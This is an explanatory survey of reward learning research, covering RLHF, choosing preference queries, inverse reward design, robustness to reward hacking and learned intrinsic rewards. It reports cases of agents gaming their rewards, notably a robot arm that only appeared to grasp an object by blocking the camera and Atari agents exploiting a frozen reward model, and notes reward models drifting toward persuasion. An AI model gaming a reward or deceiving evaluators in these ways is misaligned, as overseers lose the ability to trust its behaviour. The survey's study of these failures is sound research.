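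Two of the results were early signs of later problems. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the choices at the start of training, the reward model covered only the behaviour of an untrained agent. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to very long rallies. In the other case, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to the people watching to be holding the object. OpenAI fixed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge.

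### From a method to a research programme

A year later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed using learned rewards for tasks as broad as running a business. Under this plan, the reward model learns what the user wants, and the agent learns how to achieve it. The plan assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, much as it can learn to tell cats from dogs without a definition of either. It also assumes that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

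The second assumption fails for some tasks. For example, judging the answer to a hard yes-or-no question is no easier than working it out. Leike and colleagues reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce.

For results that nobody can judge unaided, Leike and colleagues suggested *recursive reward modelling*, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help people judge harder ones. A person training an agent to write a fantasy novel could use other agents to summarize the plot and check how the characters develop. People can train those helpers in the same way, because judging a summary is easier than judging a novel. Leike and colleagues left open whether the helpers' mistakes would grow from one level to the next.

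Leike and colleagues called reward hacking possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. In one experiment on Atari games, researchers stopped updating a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The reward model's score for the agent kept rising while the agent's actual game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues therefore recommended collecting feedback throughout training, so that people can correct a loophole once an agent finds it. They did not promise that the programme would succeed, and they set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should serve.

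### Collecting choices in rounds

Developers of language models now usually begin by training the model to imitate good answers. They then fit a reward model to people's choices between answers and use reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that companies usually repeat this sequence, collecting choices about the current model's answers, refitting the reward model and training again. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) names Claude and the Llama models among the systems trained in rounds.

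Reward models for a chat system in commercial use appear to go out of date quickly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) tested reward models on batches of choices that people made after the models' training data ended. The models correctly predicted about 55–60% of the choices in static conversations and 50–55% in interactive ones, compared with 50% for random guessing. Adding a new batch to the training data improved predictions for that batch without making predictions for earlier batches worse. Some of the low accuracy may come from disagreement between people, which no reward model could predict, but the improvement with each batch shows that training on newer choices could correct some of the errors.

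Repeated rounds of choices help only if people compare answers that differ in ways that matter. If both answers are random samples from the current model, people may never judge an unusual answer that is much better. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one remedy, in which developers fit the reward model to the choices but also favour reward functions under which some policy could earn a very high reward. The language model then produces answers that might be excellent, and the next round of choices corrects the reward model if they are not.

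### Which question to ask

Human judgements take time and money to collect, so it makes sense to ask the most informative question. In the route example, the two hypotheses predicted different answers, so the manager's choice supplies, on average, about half a bit of information about how heavily the manager weighs a near-miss. If the fast route had saved 20 minutes, the manager would almost certainly have picked it under either hypothesis, and the answer would have supplied about 0.003 bits. Marklund and colleagues' limit of one bit per yes-or-no answer is a maximum, and a badly chosen question yields far less.

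The calculation is harder with neural networks. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the choices and asked about the pairs of clips for which the models' predictions differed most. Jeon and colleagues had a simulated robot choose which kind of feedback to request. Demonstrations were best at first, when the robot had little information, and comparisons were better later for settling details. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also considers whom to ask. Each person can have their own β, so developers can send a question to someone likely to answer it reliably.

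The gains in practice have been uneven. In some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, asking about comparisons on which the reward predictors disagreed worked worse than asking about random ones. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested newer methods mainly on simulated people who always picked the trajectory with the higher reward. The methods assume that all choices come from one consistent person. When the researchers used real choices from a crowd instead, no method predicted them well, and none did better with selected questions than with random ones.

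### Teaching in more than one environment

Even perfect answers to well-chosen questions can leave the reward function unsettled if they all concern the same place. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, proved this for rewards that are weighted sums of measured features. Suppose the features are minutes of delay, near-misses and metres driven on wet floor. If the manager prefers run A to run B and never makes a mistake, the weights w must satisfy

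$$w\cdot\big(\Phi(A)-\Phi(B)\big)\ge 0$$

where Φ lists the total of each feature over a run, with later steps counted for less. Each choice rules out all the weights that violate its inequality.

The parcel robot's first building has no wet floors, so every run there has a wet-floor total of zero, and any weight for that feature satisfies every inequality. No number of answers about that building would settle the weight, but even one about the second building could narrow it down.

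The study also compared kinds of feedback. With five pieces of each kind in a small grid world, demonstrations narrowed down the weights most, because a demonstration implies that each chosen action was at least as good as every alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did, because a demonstration shows only which run is best from a given start, while comparisons can also rank two bad runs or runs with different starting points. Switching the agent off was the least informative, since it compares a run only with the same run halted.

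Larian and colleagues used these results to design a teaching method. It lists every inequality that feedback in any of the training environments could produce. It then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most inequalities not yet covered, until the chosen environments cover the list. It picks individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way.

The experiments used 50 layouts of a six-by-six grid and 50 of a world with lava, with a fifth kept for testing. For comparison, a second learner got the same amount of feedback, spread at random over the training layouts. In the grid, agents taught by the new method matched the best possible policy on unseen layouts, whichever kind of feedback they got. In the lava world, they came very close to it. Agents given the randomly spread feedback did clearly worse in both worlds, and their feedback covered only a small fraction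 of the inequalities. With demonstrations, the new method used only about four layouts in the grid and between five and six in the lava world.

Under random teaching in the lava world, the agent learned more from being switched off than from comparisons, even though comparisons are more informative in the limit. The most important thing to learn was to avoid the lava, and the stops tended to come just before the agent entered it, whereas two randomly chosen runs rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

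The teacher in these experiments already knows the true reward and never makes a mistake. A real manager does not know her own weights, so an engineer could not use the method as it stands. The advice on how to allocate a limited number of questions still applies. An engineer with a hundred questions may learn more by asking ten about each of ten buildings than by asking all hundred about one.

### Choosing between unfinished trajectories

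People usually judge clips that stop before the task is over, so they have to imagine what happens next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) examines how this affects the reward a system learns. In its example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. Suppose the robot is on the second square of a row of ten, the treasure is on the tenth, and each step loses 1 point. Clip A shows one step to the left, and clip B shows two steps to the right. Some people know that the left edge is a wall, while others believe that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

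| Clip | Steps in the clip | Total steps if the edge is a wall | Total steps if the row wraps around |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, one step left | 1 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| B, two steps right | 2 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

Christiano and colleagues' formula adds up only the reward inside each clip, so it predicts that people will tend to prefer A. Someone who knows about the wall prefers B. To fit that choice, the reward model has to reward moving right for its own sake. Similarly, a model trained on clips of chess may learn to reward capturing the queen for its own sake. Such a reward can speed up learning, as a shaping bonus does, but it mixes the person's goal with their beliefs about how to reach it.

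Knox and others had proposed a different formula, which scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one available. This formula takes the future into account, but it works only if the person's beliefs are correct. For example, someone who mistakenly thinks the row wraps around prefers A, so a robot that knows about the wall and assumes the person does too will conclude that something valuable is at the left edge.

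Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by its *bootstrapped return*:

$$\underbrace{r(s_0,a_0)+r(s_1,a_1)+\cdots+r(s_{T-1},a_{T-1})}_{\text{inside the clip}}+\underbrace{V(s_T)}_{\text{still to come}}$$

V is the person's own estimate of the reward still to come after the clip's last state, s_T. The system fits r and V together, and it can tell them apart because r is summed over the clip while V depends only on s_T. It then trains the agent on r alone, so a false belief about the edge, which ends up in V, does not affect the training.

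If r and V together reproduce all of a person's choices between clips, then r provably ranks complete futures as the person does, under two assumptions. First, the person's preferences between complete futures must fit some reward function. Second, the person must judge each clip by the future they imagine after it. This imagined future can be entirely wrong, but the effects of the clip must eventually fade in it.

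On a five-by-five grid, two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the same corner, but one of them thought the robot could pass through walls. The system recovered the same reward function from both people's choices. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. Christiano and colleagues used only 700 choices on their robot tasks, but they checked only how well the agent performed, not whether the learned rewards were correct.

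Engineers can show people pairs of clips that end in the same state. V is then the same for both clips and cancels out, so the choice depends only on r. In the simulation, this sped up learning, most of all when the person's expectations about the future strongly influenced their choices.

Fitting V does little harm if people ignore the future, because the fitted V can then be the same everywhere. But if people judge each action against what they wrongly believe was the best one available, none of the three formulas is guaranteed to recover the right reward.

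## Treating a hand-written reward as evidence of what its designer wants

A hand-written reward function is also a choice that an agent can learn from. Suppose an engineer tests a robot on lawns and dirt paths and adjusts its reward until the robot keeps off the grass. Her final reward function is evidence of what she wants on lawns and dirt paths, but not of what she would want if the robot came across lava.

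In *Inverse Reward Design*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues at Berkeley present a method that treats a hand-written reward as evidence of what its designer wants. Their robot works out which true rewards could have led the designer to write her reward function, and plans cautiously where those rewards differ.

### Working backwards from the reward

The method applies the exponential choice rule to the designer's choice of a reward function. The better the behaviour that a proxy produces in the training environment, by the true reward, the more likely she is to write it:

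$$P(\tilde r \mid r^{*}, \tilde M) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, J(\tilde r; r^{*})\big)}{\sum_{\tilde r'} \exp\big(\beta\, J(\tilde r'; r^{*})\big)}$$

Here r̃ is the proxy the designer wrote, r* is the true reward and M̃ is the training environment. J is the expected true return in that environment when the robot follows the proxy, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each possible true reward, given the proxy.

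Suppose the robot can reach its target by six steps on dirt or by a four-step shortcut with two steps on grass. The robot loses 1 point per step. The engineer could have written a proxy that sends the robot along the dirt or one that sends it over the grass, and she wrote the first. The robot considers two hypotheses about the true reward and assumes β = 0.5.

| | Each grass step costs 3 extra | Grass costs nothing extra |
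|---|---|---|
| True return of the dirt path | −6 | −6 |
| True return of the short cut | −10 | −4 |
| Chance that she writes the dirt proxy | 88% | 27% |

If the robot initially considered the hypotheses equally likely, it now gives the first a probability of about 77%. Its beliefs about lava have not changed, because the training map has no lava. The designer would be equally likely to write this proxy whether her true reward punished lava or rewarded it, even if her code explicitly gives lava a weight of zero.

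### A sum over every reward she could have written

The sum in the formula keeps the robot from favouring hypotheses that simply add points to every trajectory. It is easy to compute with two possible proxies, but in practice the weights in a reward function can take any value, so the sum runs over infinitely many proxies. For each one, the robot has to solve a planning problem to find the behaviour it would produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In one, the robot samples a limited number of proxies and sums over only those and the hypothesis it is testing.

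In the other, the robot sums over possible trajectories instead of possible proxies, which turns the problem into learning from demonstrations. The robot computes how the proxy would have made it behave in training, then treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times. The more reliable the robot assumes the designer to be, the larger β is.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

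The robot still has to decide whether to cross lava. Suppose it assigns equal probability to losing 20 points and gaining 20 points for crossing one square of lava. It can reach the target in four steps, one of them on lava, or take an eight-step detour.

| Route | Lava costs 20 | Lava earns 20 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −24 | 16 | −4 | −24 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

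A robot that is uncertain about the reward still crosses the lava if it maximizes the average reward over its beliefs. *Inverse Reward Design* therefore has the robot sample a set of reward functions from those beliefs and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward, which here is the detour.

In worst-case planning, the robot has to measure scores under every hypothesis from a common reference point. Otherwise, adding 30 points to every route in the "lava costs 20" column could change the robot's choice, even though it would not change which route is better under that hypothesis. The straight route would then score 6 and 16, and the detour 22 and −8, so the robot would choose the straight route through the lava because its worst score is higher.

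If the reference point is the robot's starting position, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. This is sensible if the robot is near lava, but not if it is blocking a fire door. In a preliminary comparison, the researchers got the best results by using the robot's typical behaviour in training as the reference point, perhaps because their test maps usually allowed similar routes.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes another reference, the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. The paper uses it to define catastrophes rather than to plan, but it suits planning too. People have already arranged much of the world to their liking, so leaving things as they are is often a reasonable default.

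### Four ways to meet lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava. The researchers measured how often robots entered lava under four conditions:

| What the robot senses | How the proxy can mislead it |
|---|---|
| A label for each terrain, including lava | The designer never tested the weight on lava |
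| Labels from two sensors that agreed in training | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| 50 raw measurements per square | The designer fitted the reward only to examples of grass, dirt and the target |
| The same measurements, sorted by a classifier | The classifier has to label lava as grass, dirt or the target |

With terrain labels, the cautious robots reliably avoided the lava, while robots that took the proxy literally were more likely to enter it. The results were similar with raw measurements, even though the robots had no feature for lava. The classifier made the task much harder for both kinds of robot, because it was fairly likely to misclassify at least one lava square on a map as the target.

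No human designers took part. The researchers drew the proxies at random in the first two conditions and set the terrain rewards themselves in the others. The experiments therefore test the robot's inference and planning but not whether people choose rewards as the formula assumes.

### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

A finished reward function shows only which behaviour the designer thought best. *Active Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of Alice, who is programming an assistant to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She penalizes price, sees the assistant pick a $6 flight with a stop, and adds a penalty for stops. It now picks the $7 nonstop flight that she wants, so she thinks she has finished. Later, it buys an overnight flight because she forgot to penalize those.

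The active method would have asked Alice to choose between two reward functions, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants most, but by choosing the second reward function she reveals that she dislikes flying overnight. The agent selects the set of reward functions for which it expects her answer to be most informative. The set is small, so the sum in the formula is short.

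A designer can reveal much more by also choosing between inferior options than by only picking the best. If a designer who makes no mistakes picks the best of ten reward functions, there are ten possible answers, or about 3.3 bits of information. If she compares them in pairs until she has ranked them all, there are 3,628,800 possible rankings, or about 21.8 bits.

The researchers tested this with simulated designers in a flight-shopping task with 20 features and a grid world with 20 hot or cold objects. They measured *regret* in new environments, meaning how much less true reward the agent earned than the best policy would. The original method did better after one question, since picking from a huge set is informative at first. But after as few as five questions, small random sets led to lower regret, and carefully selected sets lowered it further.

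If an environment has no lava, more questions about it cannot reveal the weight on lava, just as answers about the parcel robot's first building could not settle the weight on wet floors. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) therefore has the agent propose new environments. The designer revises the reward to work in each one, and the agent treats each revision as further evidence.

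Fourteen robotics experts designed rewards for a simulated car changing lanes. Rewards designed using driving cases the agent suggested led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than those designed using random or especially crowded traffic. One revealing case was a nearly empty road where the current reward made the car crash. The method can propose such cases only if engineers have a simulator that can produce them.

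### Evidence from people

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan ran the largest tests with people in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018). Designers often break a reward in one environment while fixing it in another. Ratner and colleagues let designers write a separate reward for each environment, then used the inverse reward design formula to infer a common reward from them.

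Thirty people tried this in five grid worlds, and 60 tried it with a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. They took 51.4% less time on average than with one reward for all the environments, and the resulting regret in new environments was 69.8% lower.

Part of the benefit came from treating rewards as evidence. Regret fell when the researchers applied the formula to the single rewards that people had written for all the grid worlds at once, though it fell further with separate rewards. The robots planned with the average of the inferred rewards, so these results support the inference but do not test cautious planning.

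The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. When every environment contained all five, the two approaches did about equally well. The participants also had an easier job than most designers, because the researchers showed them the behaviour their rewards were supposed to produce.

### What the inference takes for granted

The set of reward functions the robot considers has to include one close to the true reward. If the robot measures terrain only by its amounts of red, green and blue, a weighted sum of the three is unlikely to capture what the designer wants. A wrong assumption of this kind can leave the robot certain of the wrong reward. In one test of the active method, the true reward included interactions between features, but some agents assumed that it was a weighted sum of them. These agents became confident but still had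 high regret in new environments.

The robot also needs a realistic model of the designer. The formula assumes that her errors are random, but Booth and colleagues' participants often made the same mistake. A robot that trusted participant 25 too much would conclude that he or she wanted it to stand at the water and drink.

The robot must also know which environments the designer considered. If its records wrongly include a lava field, it will treat her zero weight on lava as a deliberate decision that lava is harmless. If the records leave out environments she tested, the robot will avoid things she has already approved.

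### When caution gets in the way

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combined cautious planning with questions about several environments at a time. While the cautious robots were still unsure of the reward, they often stayed near their starting point and ignored the goal. Liampas warns that an extremely cautious robot could even choose an action it knows is harmful over a useful one whose reward is uncertain.

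More information reduces the need for caution. In these simulations, the robot came close to the best performance after about 50 answers to questions about a single environment, but it never fully identified the true reward. When the questions covered several environments, it identified the reward after 10 to 30 answers. It needed about 40 when new features kept appearing. Once the robot was nearly certain of the reward, its caution barely lowered its performance.

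Caution also hinders the robot less if the robot ignores far-fetched possibilities. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proposes checking an action against hypotheses that are cautious but still plausible given the evidence. It does not resolve how to collect the necessary data about harm.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, dispense with the model of the designer. They assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation, ρ, over the behaviour of some existing policy. They then train the agent for the worst true reward that fits. If the new policy enters only situations that the existing policy also enters, its improvement in true reward is at least

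$$\rho P - \sqrt{1-\rho^{2}}\,\sqrt{D-P^{2}}$$

P is the improvement in proxy reward, and D measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the old. Improvements in both proxy and true reward are in standard deviations. With P = 1 and D = 2, a correlation of 0.8 between the two rewards guarantees that true reward improves by at least 0.2. With a correlation of 0.5, the lower bound is −0.37, so the new policy could be worse.

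Liu and colleagues tested this in five settings, including simulated traffic, an epidemic and a language model. Their agents had better worst-case results than agents that optimized a single proxy with a penalty for departing from the existing policy. Their agents also stayed competitive on the true reward. A version that assumed a known list of features lost some of its advantage when the true reward used other features.

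The method still requires someone to choose ρ, and there is no principled way to do so. Liu and colleagues chose values ranging from 0.3 to 0.9. The guarantee also does not cover lava if the existing policy never entered any.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) takes a milder approach, in which the agent learns less from proxy rewards that are likely to be wrong.

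### From lava to language models

A request to a language model leaves things out, just as a reward function does. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats the user's prompt as a proxy for what the user has in mind, including alternatives the user rejected but did not write down. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recommends systems that keep several interpretations of an instruction open, because any single one may contain a loophole.

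Language models also contain far more information about people than the robot in the lava example had. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recalled worrying that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards. Google's Gemini models can now predict that the owner probably wants to keep it. Dragan now worries that developers cannot reliably turn such information into the goal a model pursues. Asking the model is promising, but one model rejected a plan to give people fake happiness when asked to explain its answer and accepted it when asked for only yes or no.

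Persuasion is a less obvious counterpart to lava in training. If a little persuasion helps with the training tasks, a reward model may learn to favour it without learning that people dislike a lot of it. Dragan argues that keeping a range of possible reward functions open would help with such gaps. It would not help if people's feedback were systematically biased, because the model would then become confident in the wrong reward.

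## Agents that adjust their own reward to do the same task better

Inverse reward design treats a hand-written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. An older line of research takes the designer's measure of success as given and looks for the reward function that helps a particular agent score best on it.

### The optimal reward problem

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues approached the problem by asking why animals explore. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. The urge to explore appears soon after birth, too early for the animal to have learned that exploring leads to food. Singh and colleagues suggest that such drives evolved because animals that had them left more offspring.

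The designer of an artificial agent can choose its rewards by the same standard:

$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\; \mathbb E_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb E_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

Here A(r) is the agent, including its learning algorithm and all its limitations, when it uses the reward r. E is an environment it might face, h is its whole history in E, and F is the task metric, which scores each history. The agent tries to maximize its *internal reward* r, while the designer chooses r from the candidates to maximize F.

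If the candidates include a reward that copies the metric, the best candidate does at least as well on average as that one. As Sorg argued, any gain beyond that comes from making up for the agent's limits.

### Agents that plan only a few steps ahead

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) varied one limitation of the agent at a time. The agent is a bird in a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. They measured worms eaten per step.

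In the first experiment, the bird sees where the worm is, but it may have to plan eight steps ahead to reach it. If it plans only three steps ahead and the worm is further away, every plan earns zero, so it moves at random. Sorg and colleagues therefore added a bonus for doing something new:

$$R = \beta_E\,(\text{1 if the bird has just eaten}) + \beta_c\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The bracket equals 0.5 if that was two steps ago and 0.95 if it was twenty. With a positive weight on this term, the bird searches the corridors systematically.

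The researchers looked for the best pair of weights at each planning depth. At intermediate depths the bonus helped greatly, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead. It did not help at either extreme, because a bird that does not plan moves at random whatever its reward, and a bird that plans eight steps ahead already does as well as possible with a reward only for eating.

### Agents with little time to learn

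Even if a learning algorithm eventually finds the best policy, the metric can cover the agent's whole life, including the time it spends learning. Singh and colleagues tested this in a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of the four corners. The corners differ from one life to the next, so each agent must find the boxes itself. A closed box contains food. After opening it, the agent must eat on the next step, while the box is half-open, or the food escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing on each step. The metric is the number of meals.

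Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions that could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. For a life of 10,000 steps, they compared the best of these with the best one that depended only on eating:

| Situation | Best reward | Best reward for eating alone |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
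| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |

The best reward also gives points for opening a box, even though opening a box doesn't feed the agent by itself. Agents with this reward ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box until it closed, which takes ten steps on average, longer than the walk to the other box. Some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more often, but agents with those rewards didn't take the time to eat.

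In another version, lives lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. The best reward still favoured opening them, so the agents had practised by the time food appeared. Singh and colleagues point out that potential-based shaping would have helped only if its effect lasted until then. Wiewiora showed that such shaping is equivalent to changing the agent's starting estimates, which it gradually replaces as it learns. Potential-based shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged, but this is little use to an agent that will never reach that policy.

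### Agents with a wrong model of the world

The second experiment by Singh and colleagues used the bird again, but now it could see the worm only from the same square. It could plan as far ahead as it liked. However, its model of the world ignored everything it had seen earlier, so it kept predicting worms in places where it had found them before. These are the average results over 200 lives of 10,000 steps:

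| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded for eating usually got stuck and did far worse than one moving at random. The best reward put most of its weight on novelty, which kept the bird searching throughout its life. In longer runs, Sorg and colleagues compared this bird with one that remembered which corridors it had already checked. The bird rewarded mostly for novelty got only about 65% as many worms.

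Sorg and colleagues also put a dark room in the middle of a grid, where the bird's sensors could not tell one square from another. A bird rewarded only for eating kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best internal reward penalized places where the model had made errors. With this reward, the bird took the longer way around and ate 0.0895 worms per step instead of 0.0138. The same reward weights did nearly as well as specially tuned ones in a different grid, where a fan blew the bird away from the worm.

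### Changing the reward while acting

These searches had to simulate many lives to test each candidate. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, another paper from 2010, let the agent improve its reward during a single life. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as eating and novelty, and the agent changes the weights, θ, as it goes:

1. It plans a few steps ahead with its current weights, which gives each action a score, Q.
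2. It picks an action with a probability proportional to exp(τQ), where τ controls how strongly it favours high scores.
3. It receives the designer's reward, such as 1 for eating a worm.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the actions that led to the designer's reward more likely.

For the last step, the agent has to know how each weight affects its choice of action:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln \mu(a) = \tau\Big(\nabla_\theta Q(a)-\sum_b \mu(b)\,\nabla_\theta Q(b)\Big)$$

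μ(a) is the probability of action a. The gradient of Q(a) is the discounted total of each feature that the agent expects to collect if it takes action a and then follows its plan. The weight on a feature therefore rises when the agent succeeds after an action that promised more of that feature than average.

Suppose the bird starts with no weight on novelty and has two equally likely actions. The first would give 0.9 units of novelty and the second 0.1, so the average is 0.5. With τ = 1, if the bird takes the first action and finds a worm, the formula gives 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and a step size of 0.1 raises the weight on novelty by 0.04. If the second action had led to the worm, the weight would have fallen by 0.04. The full method also credits earlier actions, with less credit the further back they are.

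Sorg and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the weights converge, typically to a local optimum, where no small change would improve the result, although a very different reward might.

In a version of the worm grid where planning six steps ahead was enough, adjusting the reward clearly improved the results at every shorter planning depth and made no difference at six. The researchers then gave the bird a false model with no walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, and planning slowed it down, but birds at every planning depth tested eventually ate as many worms as possible.

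The reward could make up for such a bad model because it had a separate weight for every combination of observation and action. A reward function like that can produce any policy and is little different from a list of what to do in each situation. With a reward that had only a few general features, the bird learned faster when it planned at least three steps ahead, but fell short of the best result when it planned less.

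### Paying for the search

An agent that spends computing time on improving its reward has less left for planning. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, note that earlier work had mostly ignored this loss of planning time. They use *weak mitigation* to mean that a better internal reward exists, and *strong mitigation* to mean that the agent still performs better when the search for that reward uses part of the same computing budget.

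Their design nests one learner inside another. The outer learner, or *critic*, receives the designer's reward and chooses an internal reward for the inner learner, the *actor*. The actor uses the internal reward to plan and choose actions. The critic then evaluates those actions by the designer's reward and may change the internal reward.

In a small foraging grid, the nested agent did better than a conventional agent when they had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the conventional agent could plan far enough ahead to do better using only the designer's reward. In a larger grid, where the agents had an accurate model, the threshold was about 8 milliseconds. When the agents had to learn the model themselves, the nested agents did better at every setting tested, partly because their rewards encouraged them to explore.

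Bratman and colleagues also tested agents on the board game Othello, with an internal reward that gave each square its own weight. At the largest setting, learning the weights nearly doubled the time per move. Even so, nested agents scored better than conventional ones that took the same time per move. The agents played only one fixed opponent, so the weights may suit that opponent in particular.

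A search that costs too much for one agent may still be worthwhile if many agents can use the result.

### Internal rewards as neural networks

Bahrpeyma classes the gradient method of Sorg and colleagues with later deep-learning methods as *bi-level*, meaning that an outer level changes the reward while an inner level trains the policy. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the approach to agents that learn a policy instead of planning. Their internal reward is a neural network with parameters η, and the policy is another with parameters θ. They update each in turn:

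$$\theta' = \theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\big(J_{\text{task}}+\lambda J_{\text{internal}}\big),\qquad \eta'=\eta+\beta\,\nabla_{\theta'}J_{\text{task}}\,\nabla_\eta\theta'$$

J is the expected return under each reward, λ sets the weight of the internal reward, and α and β are step sizes. The policy learns from both rewards. The second formula computes how a small change to the internal reward would have altered the policy update, and whether that would have raised the task return. η is adjusted only to increase the task return.

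The added reward improved scores on all 15 Atari games tested, by more than 10% on nine of them. This comparison favours the new method somewhat, because the researchers tuned two of its settings for each game and left the ordinary agent at its defaults. They also tested five simulated robot tasks in which the task reward arrived only every 20 steps, and did not tune the settings for each task. The added reward helped on four of these and hurt performance on the fifth, which used a four-legged "ant" robot.

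In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) trained an internal reward over many lives. Each life began with an untrained agent, so only the reward function carried learning from one life to the next. The reward network's input could include everything that had happened in the current life.

In one grid world, object A was worth between −1 and 1 point, B was never worth more than 0, and C was worth up to half a point. The values changed from one agent's lifetime to the next. The learned reward led new agents to try A and C, avoid B, and then keep returning to whichever of A and C was better. In another world, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. The learned reward turned negative a few episodes before the swap, which weakened the agent's preference for its current favourite and made it switch sooner.

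These rewards still helped when the researchers reversed the agent's controls, added diagonal moves or used a different learning algorithm. This is compatible with Booth and colleagues' finding that changing the algorithm reordered their ranking of reward functions, because a reward can remain useful to a new learner without remaining the best one for it. Zheng and colleagues also tried two methods that carry over a trained policy instead of a reward. As long as nothing else changed, one did better than the learned reward and the other did worse, but both did poorly once the controls were reversed.

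### Searches in 2025 and 2026

*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the nested design to language models. A small language model proposes formulas that combine four ready-made scores. For household tasks in a text world, one score records whether the attempt succeeded, and the other three rate the steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. Each formula is used as the reward to train a separate copy of the model that does the tasks. The proposer's reward is that copy's success rate on tasks held back from its training.

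The researchers trained on four types of household task and tested on two others:

| Reward used in training | Success on the other two types |
|---|---|
| Success only | 29.7% |
| Plain average of the four scores | 30.5% |
| Best earlier hand-designed reward | 56.3% |
| One formula found by the search | 65.0% |
| A new formula in each round of training | 76.4% |

In mathematics, where checking the final answer already gives a reliable reward, the gains were at most a few percentage points. When the researchers reversed the sign of the score for correct formatting, the proposer learned to give that score a negative weight, so the weighted score again rewarded correct formatting.

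The search needs a lot of computation, since eight rounds of eight formulas each would take 64 training runs before the final one. Cheng and colleagues gave their method no more final training than the alternatives, and it beat a random search of the same size. They did not compare it with ordinary training that used as much computation as the search and final run combined, so in Bratman and colleagues' terms they showed weak mitigation but not strong mitigation.

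*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) likewise separates the internal reward from the reward the researchers define, in a program that invents mathematical concepts. The internal reward measures how interesting each new concept is. An evolutionary algorithm searches for the measure that leads to the most researcher-defined reward over the long term.

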